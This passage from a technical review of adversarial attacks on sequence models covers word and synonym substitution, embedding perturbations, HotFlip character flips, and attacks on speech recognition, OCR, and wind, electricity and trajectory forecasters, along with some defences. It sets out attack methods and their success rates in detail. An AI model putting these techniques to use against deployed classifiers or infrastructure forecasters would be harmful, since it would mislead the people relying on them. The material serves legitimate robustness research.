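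Their figures seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who changed fewer than one word in ten. Step size probably explains much of the difference. As in the toy example, a moderate step leaves most words unchanged, while a large one changes nearly all of them. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) also criticizes the method for treating every word as equally vulnerable. Xu and colleagues tested another attack that replaces words one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable, and stops when the label changes. It lowered the same classifier's accuracy to 75.3% with a BLEU score of 41.2, which is much better than 2.7 but still indicates heavy rewriting.

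### Why the estimate fails over a long jump

Even when a word lies in the right direction, the gradient may give a poor estimate of its effect. The sign method estimates the new loss as J(x) + η · g, which leaves out terms in the square and higher powers of the perturbation η. If η becomes ten times longer, the term η · g grows tenfold, but the squared term grows a hundredfold. The omitted terms are usually negligible when a pixel shifts by one step, but they may be larger than the estimate itself when one word replaces another.

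The hyperbolic tangent, which recurrent networks apply at every step, shows how the estimate can be too high or too low. Its slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate for a move of 0.1 is 0.1, close to the true change of 0.0997. For a move of 3 from 0, the estimate is 3, but the true change is only 0.995 because the curve flattens out. At −3 the curve is nearly flat, so the estimate for a move of 6 is only 0.06, but the true change is 1.99. An attacker who ranks words by their estimated effect will therefore overrate some replacements and overlook others that would have worked.

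Replacing several words makes this worse, because the effect of one depends on the others. In "not good", removing "not" may reverse the effect of "good" on the score. Papernot and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, uses the Jacobian of the original review throughout, so it misses such changes. Recomputing the Jacobian after every replacement would help, but each jump would still be long.

But curvature can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also ran the sign method with rounding against logistic regression, a linear model whose gradient points the same way however far the attacker moves. The attack succeeded on 32.4% of short reviews and 41.1% of long ones, somewhat more often than against the LSTM, but still failed on most. For that model at least, the main obstacle was the lack of a suitable word in the right place.

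### Perturbing the embeddings themselves

If the attacker skips the rounding, these difficulties disappear. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, added perturbations directly to the word embeddings of an LSTM. They joined the embeddings of a whole review into one long vector s and computed

r = −ε · g/‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s)

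Here p(y | s) is the probability of the correct label, and ε limits the length of the whole perturbation. Unlike the sign method, this formula moves each number in proportion to its gradient, so the words that most affect the prediction move furthest.

An average IMDB review in the dataset has 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, for a total of about 61,000 numbers. As in an image attack, every number can change a little in whichever direction raises the loss, and the recurrent connections don't stop these small changes from adding up.

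But the perturbed vectors don't correspond to any words, and someone submitting a review can only type words. Miyato and colleagues trained the classifier to give the right label despite the perturbations in order to make it more accurate on ordinary text, and they say the method is not a defence against an attacker. It reduced the error rate on IMDB reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%, while training with random noise reduced it only to 7.20%. A variant that can also learn from unlabelled reviews reduced it to 5.91%.

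"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" rescales the word embeddings to a standard size, because a network could otherwise make a perturbation of fixed length harmless by learning very large embeddings. The training also changed which words were close together, moving "bad" from third-nearest neighbour of "good" to nineteenth.

Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, found that with the settings that work best for training, these shifted vectors tend to stay closer to the original word than to any other, so replacing each vector with its nearest word restores the original review. They therefore allowed each embedding to move only towards one of its 15 nearest neighbours, and kept only the largest quarter of the moves in each review. An LSTM trained this way labelled 93.54% of test reviews correctly, against 93.58% with the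 unrestricted perturbations.

This makes each perturbation easier to interpret, because it can be described as a shift from one word towards another. The result still isn't text, because a vector that has moved part of the way from "dull" to "slow" is not the vector for "slow", and the classifier may react differently to the full replacement. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) did replace whole words, using the word indicated by the largest perturbation. In one review, changing "this" to "that" switched the classifier's label from negative to positive without changing the meaning. The paper presents this example as typical but gives no success rate. It adds that unrestricted perturbations hardly ever lead to working adversarial texts.

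### Replacing words with synonyms

Another approach is to start from words that should be harmless and check which of them fool the model. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018) describes such an attack, which needs no gradient. It tries replacing each word with each of its 15 nearest neighbours in an embedding and runs the classifier on every resulting version. It keeps the single replacement that most raises the score of the wrong label, then repeats the process on the new text. It stops when the wrong label reaches a score of 0.7 or half of the words have changed.

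The attack measures the true effect of each replacement, so the long jump from one word to another is no longer a problem. To help preserve the meaning, it uses an embedding already adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart, and it limits the distance between the averaged word vectors of the original and altered texts. For reviews and news, it also uses a language model to reject replacements that make the text much more or less probable.

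The paper reports that the attack typically replaces 10% to 30% of the words and that up to 90% of inputs are vulnerable. The 90% matches its results for Naive Bayes, a simple linear classifier. An LSTM held up better, but not well:

| Task | LSTM accuracy, original text | Random replacements | Chosen replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | 99.1% | 98.6% | 39.8% |
| Restaurant and other Yelp reviews | 95.3% | 94.5% | 24.0% |
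| Fake news detection | 93.0% | 94.6% | 37.0% |

These figures imply success rates of about 60% to 75%. A later version of the work, *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021), reports that the attack lowered accuracy on Yelp from 94.70% to 33.19% and replaced close to 10% of the words on average.

Kuleshov and colleagues attribute the weakness to accidental correlations. Most of the many thousands of words in a vocabulary are rare, and in a limited set of training texts, some will happen to appear mainly in positive reviews or mainly in genuine emails. The model learns to treat these words as evidence of that category. An attacker who can choose among several near-synonyms for each word has a good chance of finding one that misleads the model. This explanation doesn't depend on recurrence, and the attack also worked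 on convolutional networks.

### Whether the synonyms preserve the meaning

In the 2018 paper, five raters each labelled 100 texts per task in both original and altered versions. Their accuracy fell from 93% on the originals to 87% on the altered texts for Yelp reviews and from 64% to 58% for news, but rose from 87% to 93% for email. Scores for writing quality barely changed. This suggests that most of the altered texts still deserved their original label.

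The substitutions can be awkward or change the meaning of the text. In one spam message, "loan request" became "borrower petition". The paper's list of errors includes "claim responsibility for shooting" changed to "claim responsibility for filming", and "Monday" changed to "Thursday".

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how common such errors are in 4,140 adversarial news texts. The attack that produced the texts takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. Of the 26,600 replacements, only 20.2% were synonyms of the original word as used in the sentence. Another 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it".

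Embeddings did even worse as a source of synonyms. Chiang and Lee looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of each attacked word in an embedding adjusted by the same method as in the 2018 attack. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense, 1.55 were other forms of the same word, and about 27 were none of these. The count is strict, since it uses software to identify each word's sense and treats anything outside WordNet's lists as unrelated. Some of the 27 may be acceptable in context, but strictness alone can hardly explain so large a gap.

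*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) found that people generally disagreed that replacements from several attacks preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. In the study by Morris and colleagues described earlier, 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors.

Some of this criticism goes beyond what an adversarial example requires, since a positive restaurant review that mentions the wrong day of the week is still positive. The ratings from 2018 and the findings of Chiang and Lee can therefore both be right. The more serious objection is that the correct label sometimes changes. Xu and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of texts from three word-replacement attacks and concluded that all three tend to lose the original sentiment in exchange for a higher success rate. They compare this to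 cheating, since the attack fools the classifier partly by changing the review's meaning.

In DNA, some replacements are interchangeable. Cells read its four letters in groups of three, and several groups often stand for the same building block of a protein. Kuleshov and colleagues trained an LSTM to tell protein-coding stretches of mouse DNA from copies in which they had changed half of the letters at random. They then attacked it using only substitutions that leave the protein unchanged, and reduced its accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9% by replacing 9% to 10% of the letters. DNA is as discrete as text, but the attackers had an exact list of safe replacements, which no dictionary provides for English words.

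## Attacking recurrent models of signals, speech and physical dynamics

An attack on a recurrent network that takes sound waves, motion-sensor readings or wind forecasts as input doesn't have to produce real words. The inputs are real numbers, and a slightly different number is still a valid input. Attacking these networks therefore tests whether recurrence itself makes a model hard to attack, separately from the constraint of using real words.

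### What success means without a label

Every forecast has some error, so an attacker has to decide how large the error should become and in which direction. Under the definition from Papernot and colleagues given earlier, an attack succeeds if the output comes within a tolerance Δ of a chosen target sequence. Suppose a model predicts a power demand of 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 kilowatts for the next three hours, the attacker wants 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, and Δ is 0.2. A manipulated forecast of 3.1, 3.4 and 3.9 is 0.17 from the target in straight-line distance, so the attack succeeds. A forecast of 3.0, 3.3 and 3.6 is 0.45 away, so the attack fails by this definition, although the grid operator still gets a bad forecast.

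In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) distinguish three kinds of attack. An untargeted attack makes the error as large as possible, which may produce a forecast so absurd that someone notices. A targeted attack aims for a chosen sequence. A semi-targeted attack maximises the error while keeping the output within bounds, for example between 50% and 75% of a wind farm's capacity. To score a model's robustness, they combine how much the forecast error grew with how far the forecast moved towards the attacker's goal. A score of 1 means the attack achieved nothing. The error part of the score is exp(1 − attacked error / normal error), so it falls to 0.37 when an attack doubles the error.

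Papernot and colleagues tried a targeted attack on a small recurrent network trained on 100 pairs of synthetic sequences. To change one output value at one step, they used the Jacobian to find inputs with a large derivative for that value and small derivatives for the others, and changed only those inputs. In their example, they aimed to alter one output value at step 5 and another at step 8, and made large changes to only two input values, one at step 4 and one at step 6.

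The evidence is a single graph. Papernot and colleagues give no success rate and leave a quantitative evaluation to later work. Their rule for choosing the direction is also flawed. It uses the sign of the target value instead of the sign of the difference between the target and the current output, so it would push an output of 0.5 upwards even if the target were 0.2.

### How a small error grows or fades

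The hidden state gives an attacker something that a still image does not, because a change at one step can affect every later step. The simplest case is a state that consists of one number:

h(t+1) = a · h(t) + x(t)

If the attacker adds 0.01 to every input, the deviation e from the original state follows e(t+1) = a · e(t) + 0.01. The deviation starts at zero, so after T steps it is 0.01 × (1 − aᵀ)/(1 − a), or 0.01 × T when a = 1.

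| a | Deviation after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | 0.13 | 2.1 | 26 |

With a = 0.9, old errors fade as new ones arrive, so the deviation never exceeds 0.10. About two thirds of it comes from the last ten inputs. With a = 1.05, errors keep growing, and a single shift of 0.01 at the first step becomes 0.11 by step 50 without further interference.

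As with pixels, the attacker can cause a larger deviation by choosing the sign of each error. If each error were +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the typical deviation after 50 steps would be 0.02 for a = 0.9 and 0.36 for a = 1.05, about a quarter and a sixth of the values in the table. The advantage is much smaller than the factor of 390 in the image example because the attacker chooses 50 numbers instead of 150,528.

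When a model's memory fades, recent inputs affect its output most. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) reports that in large pretrained forecasting models, the steps closest to the forecast tended to be the most vulnerable. A fading hidden state is only one possible explanation, because these models need not be recurrent and recent values are usually the most informative for any forecaster.

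### Steering the hidden state

An attacker can treat the perturbation as a steering signal. This is the approach of Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, who borrow it from control theory, the study of how to steer a system through its inputs. They define a function V of the hidden state that falls as the network settles on the correct label. The attacker wants V to rise, and at each step adds

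d(t) = α · sign(∇V(h) · ∂f/∂x)

Here f is the network's update rule, h is the current state of the attacked network, and α is the largest allowed shift. The gradient ∇V gives the direction in which the state should move, and ∂f/∂x measures how the current input affects the state. Their product shows whether to raise or lower each input value.

Deka and colleagues apply the fast gradient sign method one step at a time, using only the current input and hidden state. The ordinary version passes gradients back through the unrolled network, so it needs the whole sequence before it can compute the first perturbation. With the step-by-step version, an attacker who knew the model's parameters could, in principle, add the perturbation to a voice command while someone was still speaking. The hidden state at each step already reflects earlier perturbations, so the attack also corrects itself as it goes.

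The drawback of this attack is that it cannot plan ahead. Deka and colleagues compared it with an optimal-control attack that uses the whole signal. The test network had a hidden state of just two numbers and sorted sine waves by their period. On one randomly generated wave, with a limit of 0.15 on each shift, both perturbations changed sign at about the same times, and both led the network to choose the wrong label with more than 94% confidence. Planning ahead gave no clear advantage here, but one wave and a two-number state are too little to show that it never helps.

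Deka and colleagues also prove a condition under which a suitable perturbation must exist. Suppose the network runs twice from the same starting state, once on the original input and once on the perturbed input. If the network's update pushes every pair of different states further apart, then some perturbation makes the two runs diverge steadily. The attacker has to create the first small gap, and the network would widen it even without further help. In the one-number example, this condition is a > 1. In a basic recurrent network with many units, it requires each unit's weight on its own previous value to exceed the combined size of its weights on the other units by a margin that increases where the hyperbolic tangent flattens out.

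The condition is very demanding. A network that uses the hyperbolic tangent keeps its states between −1 and 1, so two runs can't keep moving apart forever and the condition can't hold at every state. In a network with one unit, a weight of 2 and no input, one step doubles a small gap between two states near 0 but shrinks a small gap near 1 to about 14% of its size. The proof is therefore most useful for describing what can happen during part of a run. It also concerns the distance between states, and two distant states can still produce the same label.

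A network that doesn't meet the condition can still be vulnerable, because the attacker can keep perturbing the input at every step. Deka and colleagues do not report whether their trained networks meet it, so the evidence for the attack comes from their experiments.

### Digits and body movements

In one experiment, a basic recurrent network read handwritten MNIST digits as a sequence of 28 rows of pixels. It classified 96% of the unaltered digits correctly. Deka and colleagues then perturbed 10,000 test images:

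| Largest shift per pixel | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 61.34% |
| 0.1 | 29.76% |
| 0.2 | 12.83% |
| 0.3 | 10.29% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 10%. These results are close to the 10.6% accuracy, at a shift of 0.25, of the non-recurrent network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked on the same kind of digits. The two networks and attacks differ in other ways, but there is no sign that reading the image row by row protected the recurrent network.

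Another experiment used recordings from a motion sensor that people wore while they walked, sat, stood or lay down. A gated recurrent unit network took nine signals from the accelerometer and gyroscope as input and classified the activity correctly in 93.41% of test recordings. Deka and colleagues attacked 300 of the correctly classified recordings, limiting each shift to 0.15. The last two columns of the table show the wrong label that was easiest to force and how often a targeted attack produced it.

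| Actual activity | Any wrong label | Easiest wrong label | Success for that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 88.71% | walking upstairs | 54.84% |
| Walking upstairs | 84.61% | walking | 46.15% |
| Walking downstairs | 86.11% | walking upstairs | 86.11% |
| Sitting | 100% | standing | 97.73% |
| Standing | 100% | sitting | 100% |
| Lying down | 20.97% | sitting | 16.13% |

Similar activities are easy to confuse, and the network already mixed up sitting and standing fairly often without an attack. Lying down was hard to disguise as another activity, and the attack made the network mistake another activity for it only in 5.77% of the recordings of walking upstairs. A likely reason is that gravity acts along a different axis of the sensor when the wearer lies down, so a shift of 0.15 would be small compared with the difference between the classes. A continuous input gives the attacker a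 usable gradient, but a change in the direction of that gradient may still be too small to cross the boundary between classes.

### The same attack on film reviews

Deka and colleagues also attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews with 82.7% accuracy. The attack computed a perturbed embedding for each word as before, and the rounding problem arose again. To solve it, they used GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next word of a text. For each position, GPT-2 generated words that could follow the previous four. After checking the part of speech, the attack kept the 20 most likely candidates, discarded those in the wrong direction from the original word, and chose the closest of the rest.

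Deka and colleagues show their results only through two examples. In a scathing review, "really bad, so bad that even christopher lee cannot save it" became "really fantastic, so forgive that even christopher lee cannot believe it". The classifier's label changed from negative to positive, with 97.88% confidence. Much of the original complaint remains, including "a poor story", so a reader would probably still call the review negative. In the positive review, however, the attack changed the description of the story to "extremely flawed". They concede that some of their replacements do not produce meaningful sentences.

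They also point out that with so few candidates, an attacker could try each one and check the classifier's output. That would make the perturbed embedding unnecessary. The step-by-step attack caused errors in most cases on digits and sensor recordings without a helper model, but it needed a second neural network to supply words for text, where no success rate is available.

### Speech and printed words

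Speech recognition is a harder test because the attacker usually wants a particular sentence, and every character has to be right. Many recurrent recognisers output a probability for each character at each position in a sequence longer than the text. Several sequences can therefore represent the same word. For example, "c, a, a, blank, t, t" and "c, blank, a, t, t, t" both give "cat". A loss called connectionist temporal classification adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that give the same text. This sum is differentiable, so an attacker can choose any sentence as the target and use the gradient to alter the sound wave.

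In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a recurrent speech recogniser. They could alter any recording so that DeepSpeech transcribed it as a phrase of their choice, while keeping it more than 99.9% similar to the original. The attack succeeded every time. A second of speech at the usual sampling rate contains 16,000 numbers, so the attacker can combine many small changes. The altered recordings worked when the attacker passed the file directly to the recogniser, but not after being played through a loudspeaker.

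Optical character recognition (OCR) offers an even closer comparison. It turns a picture of text into characters, so an attacker can change the words it outputs by changing the pixels. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked Tesseract, a widely used OCR program whose recognition model has a convolutional layer followed by four LSTM layers. They minimised a weighted sum of the loss for a chosen word and the squared size of the change to the image.

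They took 120 pairs of words with opposite meanings and similar spellings, such as "hire" and "fire" or "ascend" and "descend", and printed the words in 16 fonts. Tesseract recognized at least 96.67% of the unaltered words correctly in every font. After the attack, it misread more than 90% of them as their opposites in 13 of the fonts. The lowest rate was 79.17%, in regular Courier. A person looking at the image still reads the original word. An attacker who edits the text itself, at least with ordinary letters, can't reverse a word's meaning for the machine without also changing it for the reader.

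Recurrence made one part of this harder. A change that makes Tesseract read "include" as "exclude" may not make it read "internally" as "externally", although both need "in" to become "ex". The LSTM's internal representation of two letters depends on the letters around them, so pasting the same perturbation over each "in" doesn't work. Song and Shmatikov avoided the problem by optimising the image of a whole line at a time. Including the context made the calculation larger, but gradient-based optimisation still found a solution.

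Errors in character recognition also carry over into any program that uses its output. Song and Shmatikov took 250 IMDB reviews for which they had already found word replacements that fooled a sentiment classifier. They then altered images of the reviews so that Tesseract would read the replacements. The classifier's accuracy on these reviews fell from 100% to 0%. The drop was this large partly because they chose reviews with replacements known to work, but Tesseract did produce the intended text for 88.7% of the images. The text Tesseract produces doesn't need to make sense, because nobody reads it before it reaches the classifier.

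### Wind, electricity and traffic forecasts

The main evidence that recurrent signal models are not always easy to attack comes from wind power forecasting. Heinrich and colleagues attacked an LSTM that predicts the output of a single wind farm for the next eight hours. It uses the farm's output over the past 12 hours and a wind speed forecast for the same eight hours it predicts. They also attacked a convolutional network that predicts wind power for the whole of Germany from weather maps. In both cases the attacker could change only the wind speeds, by up to about 0.5 metres per second.

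The power curve of a common turbine justifies that limit, because such a change in wind speed should never alter the true output by more than 10% of capacity. If a forecast moves much more than that, the changed weather cannot explain the difference and the model has made a mistake. This check takes the place of the human judgement used for images and text.

| Model | Normal error | Worst of 100 random perturbations | Projected gradient descent |
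|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, single wind farms | 12.90% | 13.01% | 15.30% |
| Convolutional network, Germany | 5.24% | 5.22% | 46.18% |

The errors are percentages of installed capacity. The attack barely affected the LSTM but made the convolutional network's forecasts almost useless. In the example they show, Heinrich and colleagues had to raise the limit to 20 times its original value to push an LSTM forecast close to a chosen target. The altered wind speeds then often had the same shape as the altered power forecast. A model that predicts more power because the weather forecast now shows much more wind is responding correctly, so the altered input is no longer an adversarial example, just like the review that changed from "dull" to "brilliant".

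Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference. An attacker can change only eight wind speeds in the single-farm model's input. For each hour it predicts, the convolutional network reads five maps of 100 × 85 points, or 42,500 wind speeds. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the effect of tiny shifts grows with the number of values. The comparison doesn't prove their explanation, because the two models also differ in architecture, task and data. But it shows that continuous inputs alone are not enough for an effective attack, and that an attacker also needs many of them or a model that reacts strongly to a few.

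Adversarial training reduced the convolutional network's error under attack from 46.18% to 7.77%, but raised its error on unaltered inputs to 6.22%. It made little difference to the LSTM because the attack had raised that model's error only slightly.

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) compared architectures more evenly in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, attacking four recent forecasting models on the same three datasets. Each model read 96 time steps and predicted the next 96, and the attacker could change every input value by up to 10%. The table shows how much their strongest attack increased the mean squared error.

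| Dataset | SegRNN (recurrent) | FreTS (plain feed-forward) | TimesNet (convolutional) | iTransformer (attention-based) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 10.6% | 10.5% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| Electricity consumption | 14.8% | 15.5% | 24.2% | 55.6% |
| Road traffic | 4.0% | 8.5% | 15.5% | 11.4% |

The recurrent model had the smallest increase on two datasets and the second-largest on the other. It was never far from the plain feed-forward model, so these figures give little reason to consider recurrence a major weakness or protection. On the traffic data, several of the older attacks made SegRNN's forecasts slightly more accurate. A rise of 4% to 15% is also modest for an attacker who may change every input by a tenth, and far less severe than the digit classifier's collapse.

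Average error can hide damage at particular moments. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attacked a convolutional forecaster of household electricity use in real time, choosing which time steps to attack. They perturbed fewer than 10% of the steps and report errors up to 2.42 times as large, measured only at the attacked steps. They say the model was most confident at those steps, but their rule picks steps with unusually wide prediction intervals, which normally indicate uncertainty. Some of the large errors may therefore come from choosing steps that were already hard to predict.

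### Models that predict physical systems

A dynamics model often has to predict far ahead, which it can do by taking each prediction as its next input. The output then has the same role as the hidden state in the worked example, and an early error can grow at every step even if the network itself has no recurrent connections.

*BadWorld* (2026) tested this kind of feedback in world models, which generate video of an environment from a starting image and a user's actions. The attack changed the starting image too slightly to notice, but it could spoil a long stretch of predictions. Later frames drifted away from the original scene or lost their structure, and the video stopped following the user's controls properly.

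Attacks can also cause large errors in models without feedback. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) examined neural operators used as fast substitutes for simulations of heat and fluid flow in nuclear reactors. Neural operators are networks that learn to predict a whole physical field, such as the temperature throughout a component, from measurements and operating conditions. Changing fewer than 1% of the inputs raised the relative error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the architecture. The attack needed no gradients, and the altered inputs stayed within the physical limits that the researchers had set.

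Limiting how many inputs an attacker can change is similar to limiting how many words an attacker can misspell. The attacker of a physical model still has an advantage, because they can set each chosen sensor value to any number within its range, whereas a word can only be changed to one of a limited set of strings.

### Which perturbations are physically possible

An attacker who alters a signal doesn't have to choose from a fixed vocabulary, but the physical world still limits the possible changes. One limit is that a measurement must keep the same altered value in every forecast that uses it. A forecaster that runs every hour on the last 96 hours of data uses each measurement up to 96 times. Many attacks compute a new perturbation for every forecast, so they may raise Monday's noon reading in one window and lower it in the next. Someone who tampers with a meter can't do that, because each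 reading is recorded only once.

Su and colleagues therefore require a single perturbation for each moment. For every measurement, their attack sums the gradients from all the windows that contain it, then moves the value in the direction that raises the total loss. The older attacks in their comparison could not coordinate the windows, so Su and colleagues picked one of the conflicting perturbations at random. This partly explains why those attacks did so badly on the traffic data.

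Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, studied models that help a self-driving car predict where other cars will go. Shifting each recorded position separately may produce a path that no car could drive, so they instead perturb the acceleration and the curvature of the path at each step, then calculate the positions from those. A small change in curvature alters the heading and therefore every later position, so errors build up in the physical system just as they do in a hidden state.

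Schumann and colleagues also found a subtler problem with earlier attacks, which altered only a car's past path. Suppose a driver intends to turn left and wants the self-driving car to predict otherwise. The altered approach may leave the driver unable to turn left. The prediction "no left turn" would then be correct, and the attack would have failed. They therefore constrain the future path too, so that the driver can still carry out the intended manoeuvre. Under these conditions, their attacks still substantially increased prediction errors and collision rates for the model they tested.

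A model is much easier to attack through a file or a data feed than through a microphone or a sheet of paper, because sending a perturbation through the physical world adds noise that the attacker doesn't control. For Tesseract, changes large enough to survive printing and scanning were usually so large that it rejected the image. Song and Shmatikov got one altered word through a printer and a scanner, which shows that the attack is possible but not that it is reliable.

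### Limiting sensitivity in advance

The worked example also suggests a defence. If a stays below 1, the deviation has a ceiling that the developer can calculate before anyone attacks. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, extend this idea to flexible nonlinear dynamics models. They can build a model so that any two input sequences u and v, starting from the same state, satisfy

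‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ γ · ‖u − v‖

Each length here covers the whole sequence, and the developer chooses γ. In the one-number example with a = 0.9, the smallest γ that works for sequences with any number of steps is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An error of 0.01 at each of 50 steps has a total length of 0.071, so the deviations of the state have a total length of at most 0.71, and their actual length is 0.60.

A recurrent equilibrium network combines a linear dynamical system with a layer of simple nonlinear functions. This layer can take its own outputs as inputs, so at each step the network solves an equation for a set of mutually consistent values, called an equilibrium. Revay, Wang and Manchester wrote the weights in terms of freely adjustable parameters so that every setting of those parameters gives a network that satisfies the bound. Developers can therefore use ordinary gradient training without checking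 or correcting the weights afterwards.

These networks are also contracting, meaning that two runs on the same input converge whatever states they start from. This is the opposite of the divergence condition in the proof by Deka and colleagues. An attacker can still move the output, but must keep adding new perturbations to sustain the change.

The guarantee covers sensitivity, not accuracy, and a model with a very small γ may respond too weakly to follow a system that reacts sharply. The guarantee is most useful when the attacker can make only small changes to the input. A text model that reads embeddings could have such a bound too, but γ multiplies the size of the change, and a single misspelling can replace an embedding with a distant one.

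## Finding the letters to change

A misspelling can move a word's embedding a long way, but most misspellings don't change the classifier's answer. By the earlier count, a text with twenty editable words has 6,860 versions with one edit and about 46 billion with three, so an attacker needs a way to find the harmful edits without running the model on every version. An attacker who has the model's parameters can estimate the effect of every edit from a gradient. An attacker without the parameters can query the model to find the words that most affect its answer, then misspell those.

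### Estimating a flip from the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, described a white-box attack on character-level models. Such a model receives each letter as a one-hot vector. Flipping letter a to letter b changes only two numbers in the whole input. The entry for a falls from 1 to 0, and the entry for b rises from 0 to 1. Multiplying this change by the gradient leaves two terms:

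estimated rise in the loss = ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

One backward pass gives the derivative for every symbol at every position, including symbols that aren't in the text. The attacker can then score every possible flip by subtraction. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a review containing "awful" is negative, and the backward pass gives these numbers:

| Flip | Derivative of new letter | Derivative of old letter | Estimated rise in the loss |
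|---|---|---|---|
| awful → axful | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| awful → awtul | 0.2 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| awful → awfil | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The best choice is "awtul". The new letter "i" has the largest derivative of the three, but removing the "f" matters more. At 90% confidence in the right label, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. The estimated new loss is 1.2, which corresponds to 30% confidence. Like a word replacement, a flip is a large change to the input, so the true figure may be quite different, and the attacker has to run the model on the altered text to check.

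If the model converts letters to embeddings, the estimated effect of swapping one letter for another is the dot product of the gradient and the offset between their embeddings. Unlike the sign matching of Papernot and colleagues, this estimate accounts for the distance between the embeddings. Using letters is a bigger advantage, because the attacker can score every symbol in a small alphabet and doesn't have to round to a valid one, and most single-letter changes leave a word recognisable.

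Inserting a letter shifts the rest of the word to the right, so Ebrahimi and colleagues treat it as a run of flips. Turning "bad" into "bxad" flips "a" to "x", "d" to "a", and the empty position after the word to "d". Deleting a letter shifts the letters after it to the left. The attacker adds up the estimates for all N flips and divides by √(2N), the length of the combined change, so that longer runs don't score higher just because they have more terms. These estimates are probably cruder than those for single flips, because each one adds up the estimates for several large changes.

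### Combining several edits

One edit is often not enough, and the best single edit may not belong to the best pair. Here is an example with three possible edits:

| Edits made | Total rise in the loss |
|---|---|
| A | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 |
| C | 0.7 |
| A and B | 1.3 |
| A and C | 1.2 |
| B and C | 2.5 |

B and C might be misspellings of two harsh words in a review, where either word, if left intact, is enough to keep the label negative. A greedy search makes the best edit at each step and never undoes it. It starts with A, adds B and ends at 1.3. A beam search keeps the b best partial solutions at each step. With b = 2, it keeps both A and B, extends each, and finds the pair worth 2.5.

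HotFlip uses a beam search and recomputes the gradient after every edit, so later estimates account for earlier edits. With a beam of width b, r edits take about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Without the gradient, the attacker would have to run the model on every possible flip at every step. A text of 200 letters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible flips, so each step would take about 14,000 forward passes per text in the beam, instead of one forward and one backward pass. With a beam of 10 and 20 edits, the attack would take about 2.8 million forward passes without the gradient, compared with about 200 forward and 200 backward passes with it. At 1,000 texts a second, the 2.8 million passes would take 47 minutes.

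### HotFlip on a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier that sorts news items into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Convolutions turn the letters of each word into a word vector, and a two-layer LSTM then processes the vectors in order. The attack used a beam width of 10 and could change at most 10% of the characters. It also rejected any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary, which ruled out changes such as "not" to "now".

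The attack made the classifier choose a wrong category with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the items. When the classifier needed to be only 50% confident in the wrong category, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about 8 in a text of 200. Around 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions. Greedy search did worse, especially when the attacker wanted high confidence. A black-box attack that tried random changes did much worse than the white-box attack.

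Changing a single letter was sometimes enough to change the classifier's label. In an item about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. The classifier was already unsure about this item. The edit also breaks the rules for plausible misspellings, because it changes the last letter and puts a capital in the middle of a sentence. HotFlip has no rule to protect outer letters, and other edits in the paper include "Alps" to "llps" and "past" to "pas!t".

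Crowd workers classified 300 original and 300 altered texts with nearly the same median accuracy, 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered ones. The two sets contained different news items, so the edits may not account for the whole gap. Readers can work out the topic of a news item from its unaltered words, but they may find it harder to identify an opinion that depends on one or two words.

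The word vectors suggest why the classifier did so much worse than the readers. When one edit changed "local" to "loral", the resulting vector was closest to those for "moral" and "coral". Changing "talk" to "taln" produced a vector close to those for "tall" and "tale". A word-level model would have replaced both misspellings with the unknown-word token, but the convolutions produced vectors that resembled those of unrelated words. The misspellings therefore distort the input before it reaches the LSTM, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether recurrence itself makes a model vulnerable.

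### The same method on whole words

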